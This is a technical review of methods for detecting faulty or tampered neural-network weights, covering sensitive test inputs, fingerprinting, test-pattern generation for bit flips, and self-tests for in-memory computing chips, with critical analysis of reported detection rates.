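Compression was the hardest change to detect, and it took ten inputs to reach a detection rate of 99.96%. The often-repeated claim of over 99% detection with fewer than ten queries comes from these results. Both parts of the method contributed to them. When stop signs were misread at random, two sensitive inputs chosen without regard to neuron coverage had a detection rate of 92.9%, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. Rotating, distorting or adding noise to ordinary face images helped somewhat, but less than the gradient search.

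More detailed outputs make the test more sensitive. A single input detected the trojan 94.1% of the time from the label alone, 99.6% when the network also gave the label's probability to two decimal places, and 100% when it listed its three most likely classes. For compression, listing the top three classes raised detection with one input from 50.3% to 100%, but giving every class's probability to two decimal places raised it only to 71.2%. Most of those probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that rounding hid the change, while the ranking of the classes still changed.

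With two inputs, comparing the top probability rounded to two decimals detected 69.9% of compression cases, fewer than the 84.7% detected by comparing labels alone. Checking both the label and the probability cannot detect fewer cases than checking the label alone, so the researchers must have compared only the rounded probability, although they describe this output as including both.

The later conference paper reports how many ordinary images a tester would need to cut the chance of a miss to 1%: 21 for the trojan, 77 and 83 for the two stop-sign attacks, and 126 for compression. Putting these numbers into the formula (1 − p)^n gives values of p, the fraction of labels changed, between about 4% and 20%. Many single bit flips change far fewer labels.

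The percentages measure the share of input sets that exposed an attack, not fault coverage, which is the share of different faults that one set would catch. He et al. drew 10,000 sets for each attack and give one success rate per attack, which suggests that they built one modified network of each kind. If so, a rate of 99.97% means that nearly every set caught that network.

The experiment with random noise most closely resembles hardware damage. When He and colleagues changed 1% of the weights in the single-layer network, their inputs detected over 95% of the changes, and the detection rate rose with the share of weights changed. But even 1% is many weights at once, so extending these results to a single bit flip is an inference. The equations help to show when it holds.

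### A hundred equations and a million weights

The derivatives form a matrix J with one row for each output and one column for each weight. To first order, a weight change δ changes the outputs by J·δ. Ten inputs to a ten-class network give 100 outputs, so J has 100 rows. If the network has a million weights, J·δ = 0 is a set of 100 equations in a million unknowns, and its solutions form a space of at least 999,900 dimensions. Any small weight change in that space leaves all 100 outputs unchanged to first order. If the outputs are probabilities, only 90 of the equations are useful, because the ten probabilities for each input must add up to 1.

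Changes to several weights can cancel in the output. Suppose an output has derivatives 2 and 1 with respect to two weights. To first order, raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2 changes the output by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.

A single bit flip cannot cancel itself in this way. If the flip changes weight j by d and leaves the others alone, J·δ is d times column j of J. The tester can see the flip if that column has a nonzero entry and the resulting change survives rounding. In principle, a single output could reveal a flip in any of the million weights if its derivative with respect to each one were large enough. The shortage of equations would matter for identifying which weight had changed, but detection only requires some difference in the output.

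Two flips can cancel only if their columns are proportional and the sizes of the two changes match. For a single input, the columns of two weights leading into the same neuron are always proportional, because both weights affect the output only through that neuron's sum. Adding a second input with a different mix of activations usually makes the columns no longer proportional, which is another reason to use several dissimilar inputs.

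Surviving rounding is often the harder condition to meet. For example, if a weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation of 1 and feeds the logit of one of two tied classes, the derivative of that class's probability with respect to the weight is 0.25. A flip in the top fraction bit raises the weight by 0.25 and the probability by about 0.06, which is visible at two decimal places. A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 6 × 10^−8 and the probability by about 1.5 × 10^−8, which two decimal places will almost never show. Even a tester who sees every digit may find no difference, because neighbouring FP32 numbers near 5 are about 5 × 10^−7 apart, so a logit of that size may round back to its old value.

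### Testing weights instead of neurons

Luo and colleagues turned the condition on the columns of J into a method for choosing inputs. The method is meant for a company that buys a trained network and wants to check it without seeing inside. A weight counts as tested if at least one input gives it a non-zero derivative, and the goal is to test as many weights as possible with few inputs.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ReLU, the average training image tested 36% of the weights, and an image of random noise tested only 12%. Ten greedily chosen training images tested about 78%, and 20 tested 82%, but 10,000 images added only four more percentage points. About 8% of the weights had a zero derivative for every training image. A bit flip that slightly changes one of these weights would not change the output for any training image, so missing it does little harm unless the network is later used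 on very different images.

To test more weights, Luo and colleagues generated artificial images. They started from a blank image for each class and adjusted its pixels until a network containing only the untested weights assigned it to that class. The full method starts with training images, which work better at first, and switches to artificial ones when the training images stop helping. With 30 inputs, it tested 92% of the weights, compared with 84% using only training images and 76% using only artificial ones.

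They then damaged the networks and checked whether the outputs changed. One of their attacks makes a large change to a single parameter, which is much closer to a bit flip than anything in He and colleagues' tests. Over 10,000 trials on each network, the detection rates were:

| Inputs | Digit classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 91.1% | 87.2% |
| 30 | 93.5% | 92.2% |
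| 50 | 97.3% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, 30 inputs tested about 92% of the weights and detected about 92% of the attacks. This suggests that most of the missed attacks changed weights that no input had tested. An older method that only covers neurons did much worse, detecting 42.2% of the CIFAR-10 attacks with ten inputs. That method doesn't use He and colleagues' sensitive samples, so the comparison doesn't show whether their method or Luo's is better.

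This attack changes a bias, a constant that the network adds to a neuron's sum for every input. A faulty weight has no effect when the neuron feeding it is inactive, because the weight is multiplied by zero, but a faulty bias is added regardless. Flips in weights may therefore be somewhat harder to detect than these figures suggest.

### Why large flips escape the approximation

A derivative describes the effect of small changes to a weight, but a flip in the top exponent bit can change a weight from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. The linear formula then gives a change in probability of more than 10^37, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. This overestimate is harmless because the tester will still see a difference in the output.

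It matters more that the linear formula predicts no change for some flips that a test can detect. On the input (1, 2), the example unit is inactive, so the derivative of h with respect to w1 is 0 and the formula predicts no change for any flip in w1. This prediction is correct for the lowest exponent bit, but any flip that raises w1 above 2 makes the sum positive. Flipping the top exponent bit does so, and h jumps from 0 to about 10^38.

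The linear approximation can also overestimate the effect of a flip. When a flip makes an active neuron's sum hugely negative, the formula predicts an enormous change, but ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero, so the network loses only that neuron's contribution, which may be quite small.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, give a formula that includes the next term. They adapted the gradient idea to language models by searching for prompts on which the model's uncertainty about the next token reacts strongly to its weights. Five such prompts detected a light form of fine-tuning with up to 98.8% accuracy. For a weight change of total size η, they bound the new probability of the expected token by

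p − η‖G‖ + ½Lη²

where p is the old probability, ‖G‖ is the length of its gradient with respect to the weights, and L limits how fast the gradient itself can change. The linear term is sure to dominate only when η is small compared with ‖G‖/L. At η = 10^38 the squared term is vastly larger, and the bound tells us nothing.

The bound also has a problem for small changes, because η‖G‖ is the largest first-order fall in probability that a weight change of size η can cause, whereas Hu and colleagues present it as a fall that any change of that size must cause. The probability falls by this much only when the change points exactly against the gradient. A change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect, for the same reason that J·δ can be zero. For a single flip, the only component of G that matters is the one for the flipped weight.

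Gradient-chosen inputs are most useful for detecting moderate flips, such as those that double a weight or shift it by a few tenths, because the derivative still approximates their effect reasonably well and tests with ordinary images often miss them.

### Tests with actual bit flips

Later researchers included bit flips in their tests and found a better place to put the inputs. In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) move a natural image to a point where several classes are almost tied, then detect changes from the label alone. Their proof that more tied classes make an input more sensitive is weak because it measures sensitivity by cross-entropy, which is above zero for an undecided network even when nothing has changed.

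A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If k classes are exactly tied and a weight change shifts their scores at random, the predicted label stays the same with probability 1/k. It therefore changes with probability 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports measured rates close to these. One input placed by the 2024 method detected slight retraining of an ImageNet classifier's last layer 56.3% of the time with two tied classes, 68.9% with four and 88.7% with ten. A sensitive sample detected it 35.4% of the time.

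For the same activations, the gradient objective S is larger at a two-way tie than at a ten-way tie, in the ratio 0.25 to 0.09. The search therefore moves toward two-way ties, even though a random change is less likely to alter the label there. *SDBF* accordingly describes inputs near class boundaries as clearly better than inputs chosen by gradient.

For bit flips, however, the difference almost disappears. In the same ImageNet tests, a single sensitive sample detected 91.2% of the bit-flipping cases, its best result for any type of change. The 2024 method detected between 90.4% and 93.9%, depending on the number of tied classes, and the newer method in *SDBF* detected between 91.5% and 94.2%. *SDBF* explains that the flips left the network unable to classify anything properly. However, the predictions of a completely ruined network with 1,000 classes should differ from nearly all the reference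 labels, so rates near 91% suggest that some of the networks kept part of their accuracy.

Flips that ruin a network in this way are typical of deliberate attacks. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched for the most damaging bits in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier. Flipping just 13 of its 93 million bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. The 91% detection rate therefore applies to networks that a few ordinary images would also have exposed. For a single random flip of moderate size, the best guide is still Luo and colleagues' result for one changed bias, where ten inputs detected about 80% to 90% of changes and fifty detected over 95%.

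## Test images that change their predicted label when weights are faulty

Luo and colleagues chose their inputs by studying the healthy network and corrupted it only afterwards, to see how well the inputs worked. A tester can also choose inputs by making many copies of the network, corrupting each one differently, and searching for images that the corrupted copies label differently from the healthy network. During the test, the tester compares only the labels. Two groups tried this in 2023, one with widespread random corruption and the other with deliberate attacks.

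### From one image per fault to a compact set

Moussa, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Test Pattern Generation and Compaction for Deep Neural Networks*, started with neurons whose output is stuck at a fixed value. They took the idea from circuit testing, where engineers often assume that a wire is stuck at 0 or 1. A faulty weight, multiplier or activation function can affect the network's predictions only by changing some neuron's output, so they used stuck neurons to represent all these faults.

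For each stuck neuron, they looked for an image on which the healthy and faulty networks disagreed as much as possible. They measured the disagreement by

o(x, f) = ‖softmax(Net(x)) − softmax(Net_f(x))‖²

where Net is the healthy network and Net_f is the network with fault f. The formula takes the difference in probability for each class, squares it and adds up the squares. The search adjusts the pixels of x by gradient to raise this total. In a small digit classifier with one neuron stuck at 0, 95% of the images made this way changed their label. Only 15% of random images did, and 20% of adversarial images, which are ordinary images altered slightly to increase the network's error.

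Using one image per fault is wasteful, because an image made for one fault often detects others too. In the researchers' example, six images were made for six stuck neurons. One image detects four of the faults and another detects the other two, so the tester can discard the remaining four images. Reducing a test set without losing coverage is called test compaction. The researchers' program repeatedly picks the image that detects the most faults not yet covered, which made the test sets 2.6 to 15.5 times smaller. Grouping similar images and keeping one from each group reduced the sets further.

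### The max-min search

Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2023), in *Compact Test Pattern Generation For Multiple Faults In Deep Neural Networks*, moved from stuck neurons to corrupted weights and made compaction part of the search. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Corrupt N copies of the network at random. These copies form the fault list F.
2. Search for the image whose smallest disagreement over the whole list is as large as possible:

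   x* = argmax_x min_{f ∈ F} o(x, f)

3. Add x* to the test set, and remove from F every fault that changes its label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Taking the minimum focuses the search on the fault that is hardest to detect. Suppose one image gives disagreements of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.01 for three faults, and another gives 0.6 for each. The first image has the higher average, but it almost certainly misses the third fault. The max-min rule selects the second image, which has a chance of detecting all three.

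A large disagreement does not guarantee a new label. In a ten-class network, the measure can reach almost 0.9 while the top class stays the same, if one network gives that class a probability near 1 and the other gives it only slightly more than the rest. The label can also change when the disagreement is tiny. If the healthy network gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%, and the faulty one reverses these numbers, the label changes although the measure is only 0.0008. The search needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and the label changes in jumps, so the researchers maximise the disagreement and then check the label separately.

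The procedure also assumes that some image can expose every fault on the list. If a fault changes no label, the minimum stays close to zero for every image and the loop never ends. This isn't a problem when the faults are severe, but in a list of random single bit flips, most would change few labels or none.

### Two images for a CIFAR-10 network

Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori tried the procedure on three networks. Two classified MNIST digits. One of these was a plain network with three layers of 20 neurons, and the other was LeNet-5, a small, widely used image network. The third was a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. For each setting, they fixed the share of weights to corrupt and the share of bits to flip in each of those weights. After building the images, they tested them on 1,000 faulty networks that had not been on the list.

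| Network | Weights corrupted | Bits flipped in each | Faults on the list | Images | Coverage of 1,000 unseen faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer digit network | 5% | 100% | 50 | 10 | 98.6% |
| | 10% | 70% | 100 | 9 | 98.7% |
| | 10% | 50% | 150 | 13 | 98.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 5% | 100% | 50 | 4 | 97.8% |
| | 10% | 70% | 150 | 24 | 98.6% |
| | 10% | 50% | 200 | 31 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 5% | 100% | 50 | 2 | 99.9% |
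| | 10% | 70% | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| | 10% | 50% | 200 | 21 | 99.5% |

Coverage of the listed faults was always 100% because the procedure doesn't stop until the list is empty. The last column is more informative because it shows coverage of unseen faults, which Moussa and colleagues call the most important measure. With two images, the test missed one of the 1,000 unseen faulty CIFAR-10 networks.

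These faults are far more severe than a stray bit flip. In a network of 10,000 weights with 32 bits each, flipping every bit in 5% of the weights changes 16,000 bits, as does flipping half the bits in 10% of the weights. By comparison, the Rowhammer attack of Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits.

The change to each weight is also severe. Flipping all 32 bits of an FP32 number reverses its sign and turns a small number into a large one, so 0.1 becomes about −45 and 0.01 becomes about −440. When half the bits flip at random, a few weights will become infinity or "not a number". A network of 10,000 weights would have about four of these, enough to spoil nearly every answer. The weights may not have been in FP32, since the researchers describe the format as "floating fixed point 32", and errors in a fixed-point format would be bounded. Even so, they report that flipping half the bits in only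 5% of the weights significantly lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy.

A ruined network is easy to detect with ordinary images. If its labels are unrelated to the healthy network's, an image keeps its label about one time in ten, so two ordinary images would detect 99% of such networks and three would detect 99.9%. If it gives every image the same label, as the irradiated board did with "bird", any two images with different reference labels will detect it. This may be why two images were enough for the CIFAR-10 network. Moussa and colleagues did not run ordinary images on the same faulty networks, so we don't know how much their search improved detection.

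The digit classifiers' results are harder to explain this way. LeNet-5 needed 31 images to cover 200 faults, which suggests that some damaged copies still labelled many images as before. The search may also have had difficulty finding useful images. The published procedure adds one image per round, but this run took 127 rounds to produce 31 images, presumably because most rounds found an image that detected no new faults and the program discarded it. The run was also the slowest, at about two hours and 20 minutes.

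We also can't tell from the table how the number of images depends on fault severity. For the CIFAR-10 network, the number rose from 2 to 21 between the first setting and the last, but the fault list also grew, from 50 to 200, and a longer list needs more images even if the faults are equally severe.

### Telling faulty networks apart

In *NNTesting*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who uses the search of Rakin and colleagues to choose a few bits to flip. They regard such an attack as easy to notice because accuracy falls so far, so they aim instead to find the flipped bits and restore them without reloading or inspecting every weight.

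They ran the attack many times on networks with 8-bit weights, using different images to guide it, and obtained 4,000 distinct faulty networks. They used 1,000 of these, which they call profile models, to build the test inputs, and kept the other 3,000 to evaluate those inputs. All the flips were in the most significant bits of the weights, and most were in a few layers.

To make an input, the program starts from an image in the dataset and moves it towards a boundary between classes, looking for a place where the healthy network F and a faulty network F′ give different labels. Leaving out the details of each step, it minimises

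α · L(F, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(F′, x, y′)

where y and y′ are two different labels. The loss L is small when a network gives its intended label a high probability, so the total is small when F is confident of y and F′ is confident of y′. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each network counts. This produced tens of thousands of candidate inputs for most networks, and the program then had to cut them down.

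If detection were the only goal, the program could discard any input that caught no additional fault. Finding the flipped bits requires more inputs, as a small invented example shows:

| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | cat | dog | ship |
| Fault A | dog | dog | ship |
| Fault B | dog | cat | ship |
| Fault C | bird | dog | car |

Input 1 alone detects all three faults. But the network labels it "dog" under both fault A and fault B, so the tester needs input 2 to tell them apart. Each fault produces a different pair of labels for inputs 1 and 2, so input 3 is unnecessary.

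Wang and colleagues call it a collision when two faulty networks give the same label on every input. Their program tries removing random batches of inputs and restores a batch if the number of collisions rises. It then tries removing the remaining inputs one at a time. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it reduced 72,808 candidates to 140 inputs.

To repair a faulty network, the user runs the test inputs through it and compares the predicted labels with those recorded for the 1,000 profile models. The profile models with the most similar labels suggest where the flipped bits might be. The user restores those bits one by one, checks each change on a small validation set, and stops when the labels on the test inputs are acceptable again. Repairing ResNet-20 took 5.7 attempts on average.

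### What the 94.76% measures

The abstract of *NNTesting* reports a "detection success rate" of up to 94.76% with 140 inputs on CIFAR-10. This most likely means the share of unseen faulty networks that the procedure repaired, not fault coverage. Wang and colleagues never define success formally, but they report the rate beside the number of repair attempts, in a discussion of detection and repair together. A network that counts as a failure may still have given many wrong labels on the test inputs.

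These are the results for the better known of their two generation methods, which moves the image in many small steps:

| Network and dataset | Inputs kept | Collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 306 | 589 | 85.96% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 109 | 5 | 77.03% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 101 | 5 | 76.83% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 140 | 132 | 94.76% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 41 | 0 | 80.48% |
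| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 0 | 69.03% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 134 | 9 | 70.96% |

The collision counts give a minimum detection rate for the profile models. An undetected network gives the healthy label on every input, so any two undetected networks collide, and k of them cause k(k − 1)/2 collisions. With no collisions, at most one of the 1,000 profile models can go undetected. With the 132 collisions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, at most 16 can, so the inputs detected at least 98.4% of those models. The rate for the 3,000 unseen networks is unknown, but these were also badly damaged, so there is little reason to expect it to be much lower.

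Repair could fail even when the inputs distinguished all the profile models. VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 had no collisions but the lowest success rate. Wang and colleagues also made six input sets for LeNet-5, with between 268 and 585 inputs, and all six had a success rate of exactly 85.96%. Better inputs apparently could not help with the remaining 14% of faulty networks. The researchers mainly attribute these failures to patterns of flips that occurred only in the unseen networks. If no profile model has a flip in a certain bit, the user cannot locate that bit from the profile models' records. They also attribute part of the loss to compaction, but the identical results for sets of such different sizes make that less convincing.

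### Are labels enough?

Moussa and colleagues argue for comparing only labels rather than scores. The buyer of a trained network may have to treat it as a black box, and scores vary slightly from run to run even on a healthy accelerator. They also argue that a fault that causes no misclassification can safely be ignored.

The argument about black boxes supports testing from outside, but many finished products output scores as well as labels. The argument about normal variation is stronger, particularly for analogue chips, whose weights are physical quantities that drift. This argument works best when the healthy network is confident about each test image, because small variations then cannot change the label. The max-min search tends to find such images because disagreement reaches its maximum of 2 when the healthy network is certain of one class and the faulty network is certain of another.

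Only a serious fault can switch the network from one confident prediction to another. A subtle fault changes the label only when the top two classes are nearly tied. Normal variation can also change the label in that case, so a label test sensitive enough to detect subtle faults cannot completely avoid false alarms. Neither Moussa and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how often their images would raise false alarms on real hardware.

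A fault can be harmful even if every test image keeps its label, because the test covers only a few images. Suppose a fault changes one label in 200. A test with 31 ordinary images would miss it 86% of the time, although the fault would cause about 5,000 errors in a million uses. Specially made images reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Earlier experiments give an idea of how much sensitivity is lost by checking only the predicted label. *AI Eye Charts* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) reviews 13 methods for choosing test images. In one, Liu and colleagues ran 60 images through two small classifiers and detected more than 94% of faulty networks by every measure they tried except a change in the top label. The other measures included changes in the confidence scores and in the top five classes. In another, Chaudhuri and colleagues used labels to test a chip that runs a digit classifier.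 Ten or eleven images detected 90% of the stuck bits in the sign and exponent of 32-bit numbers, but only 30% of those in the fraction.

Reading the scores helps detect these smaller faults. In *Uncovering hidden vulnerabilities in CNNs through evolutionary-based Image Test Libraries*, Turco, Ruospo and colleagues (2023) targeted hard-to-detect weight faults. According to Porsia and colleagues, Turco's team flipped sign and fraction bits in three CIFAR-10 classifiers and detected over 75% of the flips with 50 images, by comparing either all the logits or only the highest one. The networks and faults differ from Chaudhuri's, so the gap between 30% and 75% only roughly indicates how much reading the scores helps.

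A tester who can also rewrite the weights can check connections more directly, one at a time. In *Detecting hard synapses faults in artificial neural networks*, Krcma, Kotasek and Lojda (2019) choose a route through the network that includes the connection being tested, set the other weights on the route to 1, and set the weights elsewhere to a fixed value. This makes the expected output easy to calculate, and a different output points to a fault in that connection. They found 92% to 100% of injected faults with well-chosen settings, but none with some bad settings. The method can locate a single permanent fault, but they tested it on a network with only 1,568 connections, and it would be far too slow for a network with millions.

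### Single bit flips

In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) tested single random bit flips, the most ordinary hardware fault, which neither of the 2023 experiments had tested. They injected 16,640 flips, one at a time, into the 32-bit weights of eleven trained image classifiers. They then ran all 10,000 images of the standard test set on each faulty network and called a fault critical if it changed the label of at least one image.

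Between 484 and 1,614 of the faults were critical, depending on the network, or about 3% to 10%. This supports the view that anyone who needs only the label can ignore most faults. If a fault changes none of 10,000 labels, it probably changes fewer than 0.03% of the labels of similar images. Flips in the top exponent bit may account for most of the critical faults in the five MNIST networks, since about 520 of the 16,640 flips would have landed in that bit and each network had between 484 and 661 critical faults.

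Bellarmino and colleagues wanted to find the critical faults with fewer images. They ranked the images by EL2N, the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, where the true class has probability 1 and the rest have 0. The distance is 0 for a confident correct prediction and about 1.41 for a confident wrong one. A tie between the true class and one other gives about 0.71, halfway between. They kept the images with scores near 0.71, which are close to a boundary between classes.

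For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this left 211 images, which detected 822 of the 826 critical faults. The same number of random images detected 496 on average. By the formula for random inputs, 211 random images have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that changes at least 1.4% of labels. Most of the 330 faults they missed must therefore change fewer labels than that, and the chosen images detected nearly all of them.

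The method did not always produce a small test set. On MNIST, 29 images were enough to detect all 581 critical faults in ResNet-18. But for LeNet on CIFAR-10, which was only 79% accurate, it took about 2,530 images to detect 1,151 of 1,158 faults. For MobileNetV2, an efficient network for phones, about 1,420 images detected only 1,122 of 1,614 faults. Weak networks classify many images with low confidence, which may explain why LeNet needed so many test images. But MobileNetV2 was 92% accurate, so its result must have another cause.

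### Faults that were not on the list

A test built from a fault list might work only for faults like those on the list. Moussa and colleagues tested their images on 1,000 new faults, but drew these from the same random generator, with the same share of weights and bits affected. Their results show that 50 to 200 example faults are enough to represent a generator of severe faults. They did not try images made for one setting on faults from another, which would have been a harder test.

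Wang and colleagues likewise used one attack for all 4,000 networks. They expect their test inputs to work against other attacks too, because they think any attacker will look for the same vulnerable bits. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. An attacker who knows about the test inputs could also look for harmful flips that don't change the labels of those inputs, as Hong and colleagues did when they changed the label of one chosen picture and few others.

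In an older experiment, Meng, Hosseini and Yang (2021) did vary the severity. *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators* used ordinary test images and three types of fault: random bit flips, flips in the top bit, and the gradual drift of stored values. For each image, they counted how often each type of fault changed its predicted label. An image's score is the sum of these rates minus their standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation favours images that respond to all three types. For example, rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 2.7, while rates of 1, 1 and 0.7 give about 2.5.

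Meng and colleagues chose the images using fault rates of 0.05% to 5%, then tested them at rates down to 0.01%. For VGG-16, enlarging the set from 5 images to 20 reduced the share of missed faults from 5% to 2%. They had only 60 faulty networks at each rate, so the number of misses fell from about three to about one. In a smaller network, the test needed 20 images to work well at the 0.01% rate, but faults at that rate hardly lowered the network's accuracy. They take this as a sign that the test misses mainly faults that matter little.

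Coverage can fall much faster than this. Kundu and Basu, whose method Porsia and colleagues review, trained a second neural network to generate test images for an 8-bit LeNet-5. Thirty of these images detected every faulty network when 0.4% of the weights had a flipped top bit, but only 40% of the faulty networks when 0.025% did. LeNet-5 has roughly 60,000 weights, so these shares correspond to about 240 and 15 corrupted weights. Both are far fewer than the thousands that the mildest setting of the max-min experiment would corrupt in a network of that size.

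The EL2N method avoids the problem of the fault list because it chooses images using only the healthy network's outputs. When Bellarmino and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with newly drawn faults, the chosen images detected between 99% and almost 100% of the critical faults each time. The new faults were again random single bit flips, but they had played no part in choosing the images.

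### Fewer images and less storage

The group behind the max-min search has since worked mainly on making the tests smaller. *Compressed Test Pattern Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) saves storage by building all the test images from a shared set of basis images. Each test image is a weighted sum of the basis images, so the device stores only the coefficients for each one. The paper reports coverage of up to 99.99% and compression by a factor of up to 307.2. A colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so replacing each image with ten numbers would give exactly this factor. If that is where the figure comes from, it leaves out the basis images, which the device must also store. With the basis images included, a set of 20 test images made from ten basis images would be compressed by a factor of about two.

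Moussa presented another approach at the IEEE International Test Conference. According to the abstract in the conference's *Program for Wednesday, September 24th* (2025), the tester first decides how many images fit in memory and then optimises them all together. If the images were instead chosen one at a time, an early choice might work poorly with later ones. The abstract reports 100% coverage, higher than random or adversarial inputs achieved.

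Gheshlaghi, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Functional Test Pattern Generation for DNNs Using Evolution Strategies*, stopped using gradients to find the images, because the number of faults that a set detects changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They use an evolution strategy, which generates a batch of random candidates and draws the next batch from around the best ones. This lets them optimize directly for high coverage with few images, instead of using the smooth disagreement measure as a substitute. They report up to 100% coverage with as few as one-sixteenth of the images that a gradient-based method needed. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, had already reduced the test to a single input, but their method compares the output scores and not just the label.

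The abstracts of these newer papers give the best results but not the severity of the faults. Coverage of 100% would be a major advance for single bit flips that change few labels, but only a small improvement for networks with 5% of their weights corrupted, since two test images had already come close to 100% for those in 2023.

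## A single test input for networks computed inside memory chips

On a digital chip, a healthy network should repeat its reference output exactly if the order of the additions is fixed. Some newer chips instead store the weights as electrical conductances and multiply with analogue currents inside the memory. Two healthy chips of this kind give slightly different outputs for the same image, and a single chip's outputs change as it ages. A test therefore needs a tolerance, whose width limits which faults the test can detect.

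### Multiplying with a grid of conductances

*RACE-AIMC* (2026) describes a crossbar as a grid of row and column wires with a memory device at every crossing. The device is often a memristor, whose conductance can be raised or lowered with a voltage pulse and stays the same without power. To compute a layer, the chip applies a voltage V_i to each row i. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance G_ij, and the currents in column j add up:

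I_j = Σ_i V_i · G_ij

The current in each column is the weighted sum for a neuron, and the chip produces it in one physical step. For example, if two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts and the devices in a column have conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens, the column current is 2 + 2 = 4 microamperes. If the first device is stuck at 1 microsiemens, the current drops to 2.1 microamperes.

Converters at the edges of the grid turn digital inputs into voltages and the column currents back into numbers. A conductance can't be negative, so the design simulated in *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core* (Serlis, Xun and colleagues, 2025) uses two devices per weight and subtracts one current from the other.

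*Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) describes the main faults. Manufacturing defects or wear can leave a memory device stuck in one state. A write can fail, reading a device can disturb its state, and a device can lose its state over time. Even without such faults, two devices programmed to the same state differ slightly (device-to-device variation), and some types of device settle at a different conductance each time the chip programs them (cycle-to-cycle variation).

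Conductance also drifts. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) models this by multiplying the programmed conductance by (t/t₀)^v, where t is the time since programming, t₀ is one second and v is a drift coefficient. With v = −0.01, chosen here for illustration, a device loses 11% of its conductance after a day but only 16% after a year. A reference recorded just after programming would soon be out of date.

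*RACE-AIMC* points out that a real chip keeps its own pattern of errors from one run to the next, so a tester could in principle record that pattern and allow for it. The small random error in each reading, however, changes every time.

### One image with a known output distribution

The one-shot test that Ahmed and Tahoori proposed in 2023 uses a single image. For an ordinary picture, the mean and spread of a network's output scores depend on the picture and the network. Ahmed and Tahoori instead construct an image for which the healthy network's scores have mean 0 and variance 1:

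1. Start from random noise or a stock photograph.
2. Run it through the healthy network and calculate the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of the scores.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce a loss such as μ̂² + (1 − σ̂)².
4. Repeat, using smaller steps as the search goes on.

The chip stores the finished image. To test itself, it runs the image once, calculates μ̂ and σ̂ from the new scores, and measures how far they are from 0 and 1. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

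D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · ln(P(i) / Q(i))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If both are normal distributions, with means μ̂ and μ and standard deviations σ̂ and σ, it becomes

D = ln(σ/σ̂) + (σ̂² + (μ̂ − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½

Setting μ = 0 and σ = 1 gives

D = −ln σ̂ + (σ̂² + μ̂²)/2 − ½

Suppose a fault moves the mean to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.1. Then D = −0.0953 + (1.21 + 0.01)/2 − 0.5, or about 0.015. The test raises an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

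For small shifts, D is close to m²/2 + s², where m is the shift in the mean and s the shift in the standard deviation. Halving both shifts therefore cuts D to a quarter.

The search rewards an image only for giving the healthy network the right mean and spread. Unlike the search for sensitive samples, it does not also reward a strong reaction to changed weights. Ahmed and Tahoori report that noise in the weights nevertheless changes the network's response to the finished images much more than its response to ordinary ImageNet pictures.

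### Setting the threshold

Ahmed and Tahoori recommend a threshold close to the value of D on the fault-free network. In one experiment with three fault rates, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ raised coverage from 99.1–99.7% to 100% at every rate. D reaches 10⁻⁴ when the mean shifts by 0.014 or the standard deviation shifts by 0.01. It reaches 10⁻⁷ when either shifts by about 0.0004.

In a simulation, such a low threshold costs nothing, because the fault-free network gives exactly the same scores every time. On a real chip, reading noise shifts the scores a little on each run. If it shifts each of C scores independently by a typical amount τ, the average D is about

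3τ²/(2C) + τ⁴/4

With 1,000 classes and a τ of only 0.02, this is 6 × 10⁻⁷. A healthy chip would then fail most tests at the 10⁻⁷ threshold. Ahmed and Tahoori do not report a false-alarm rate, so their experiments don't show which threshold a real chip could use.

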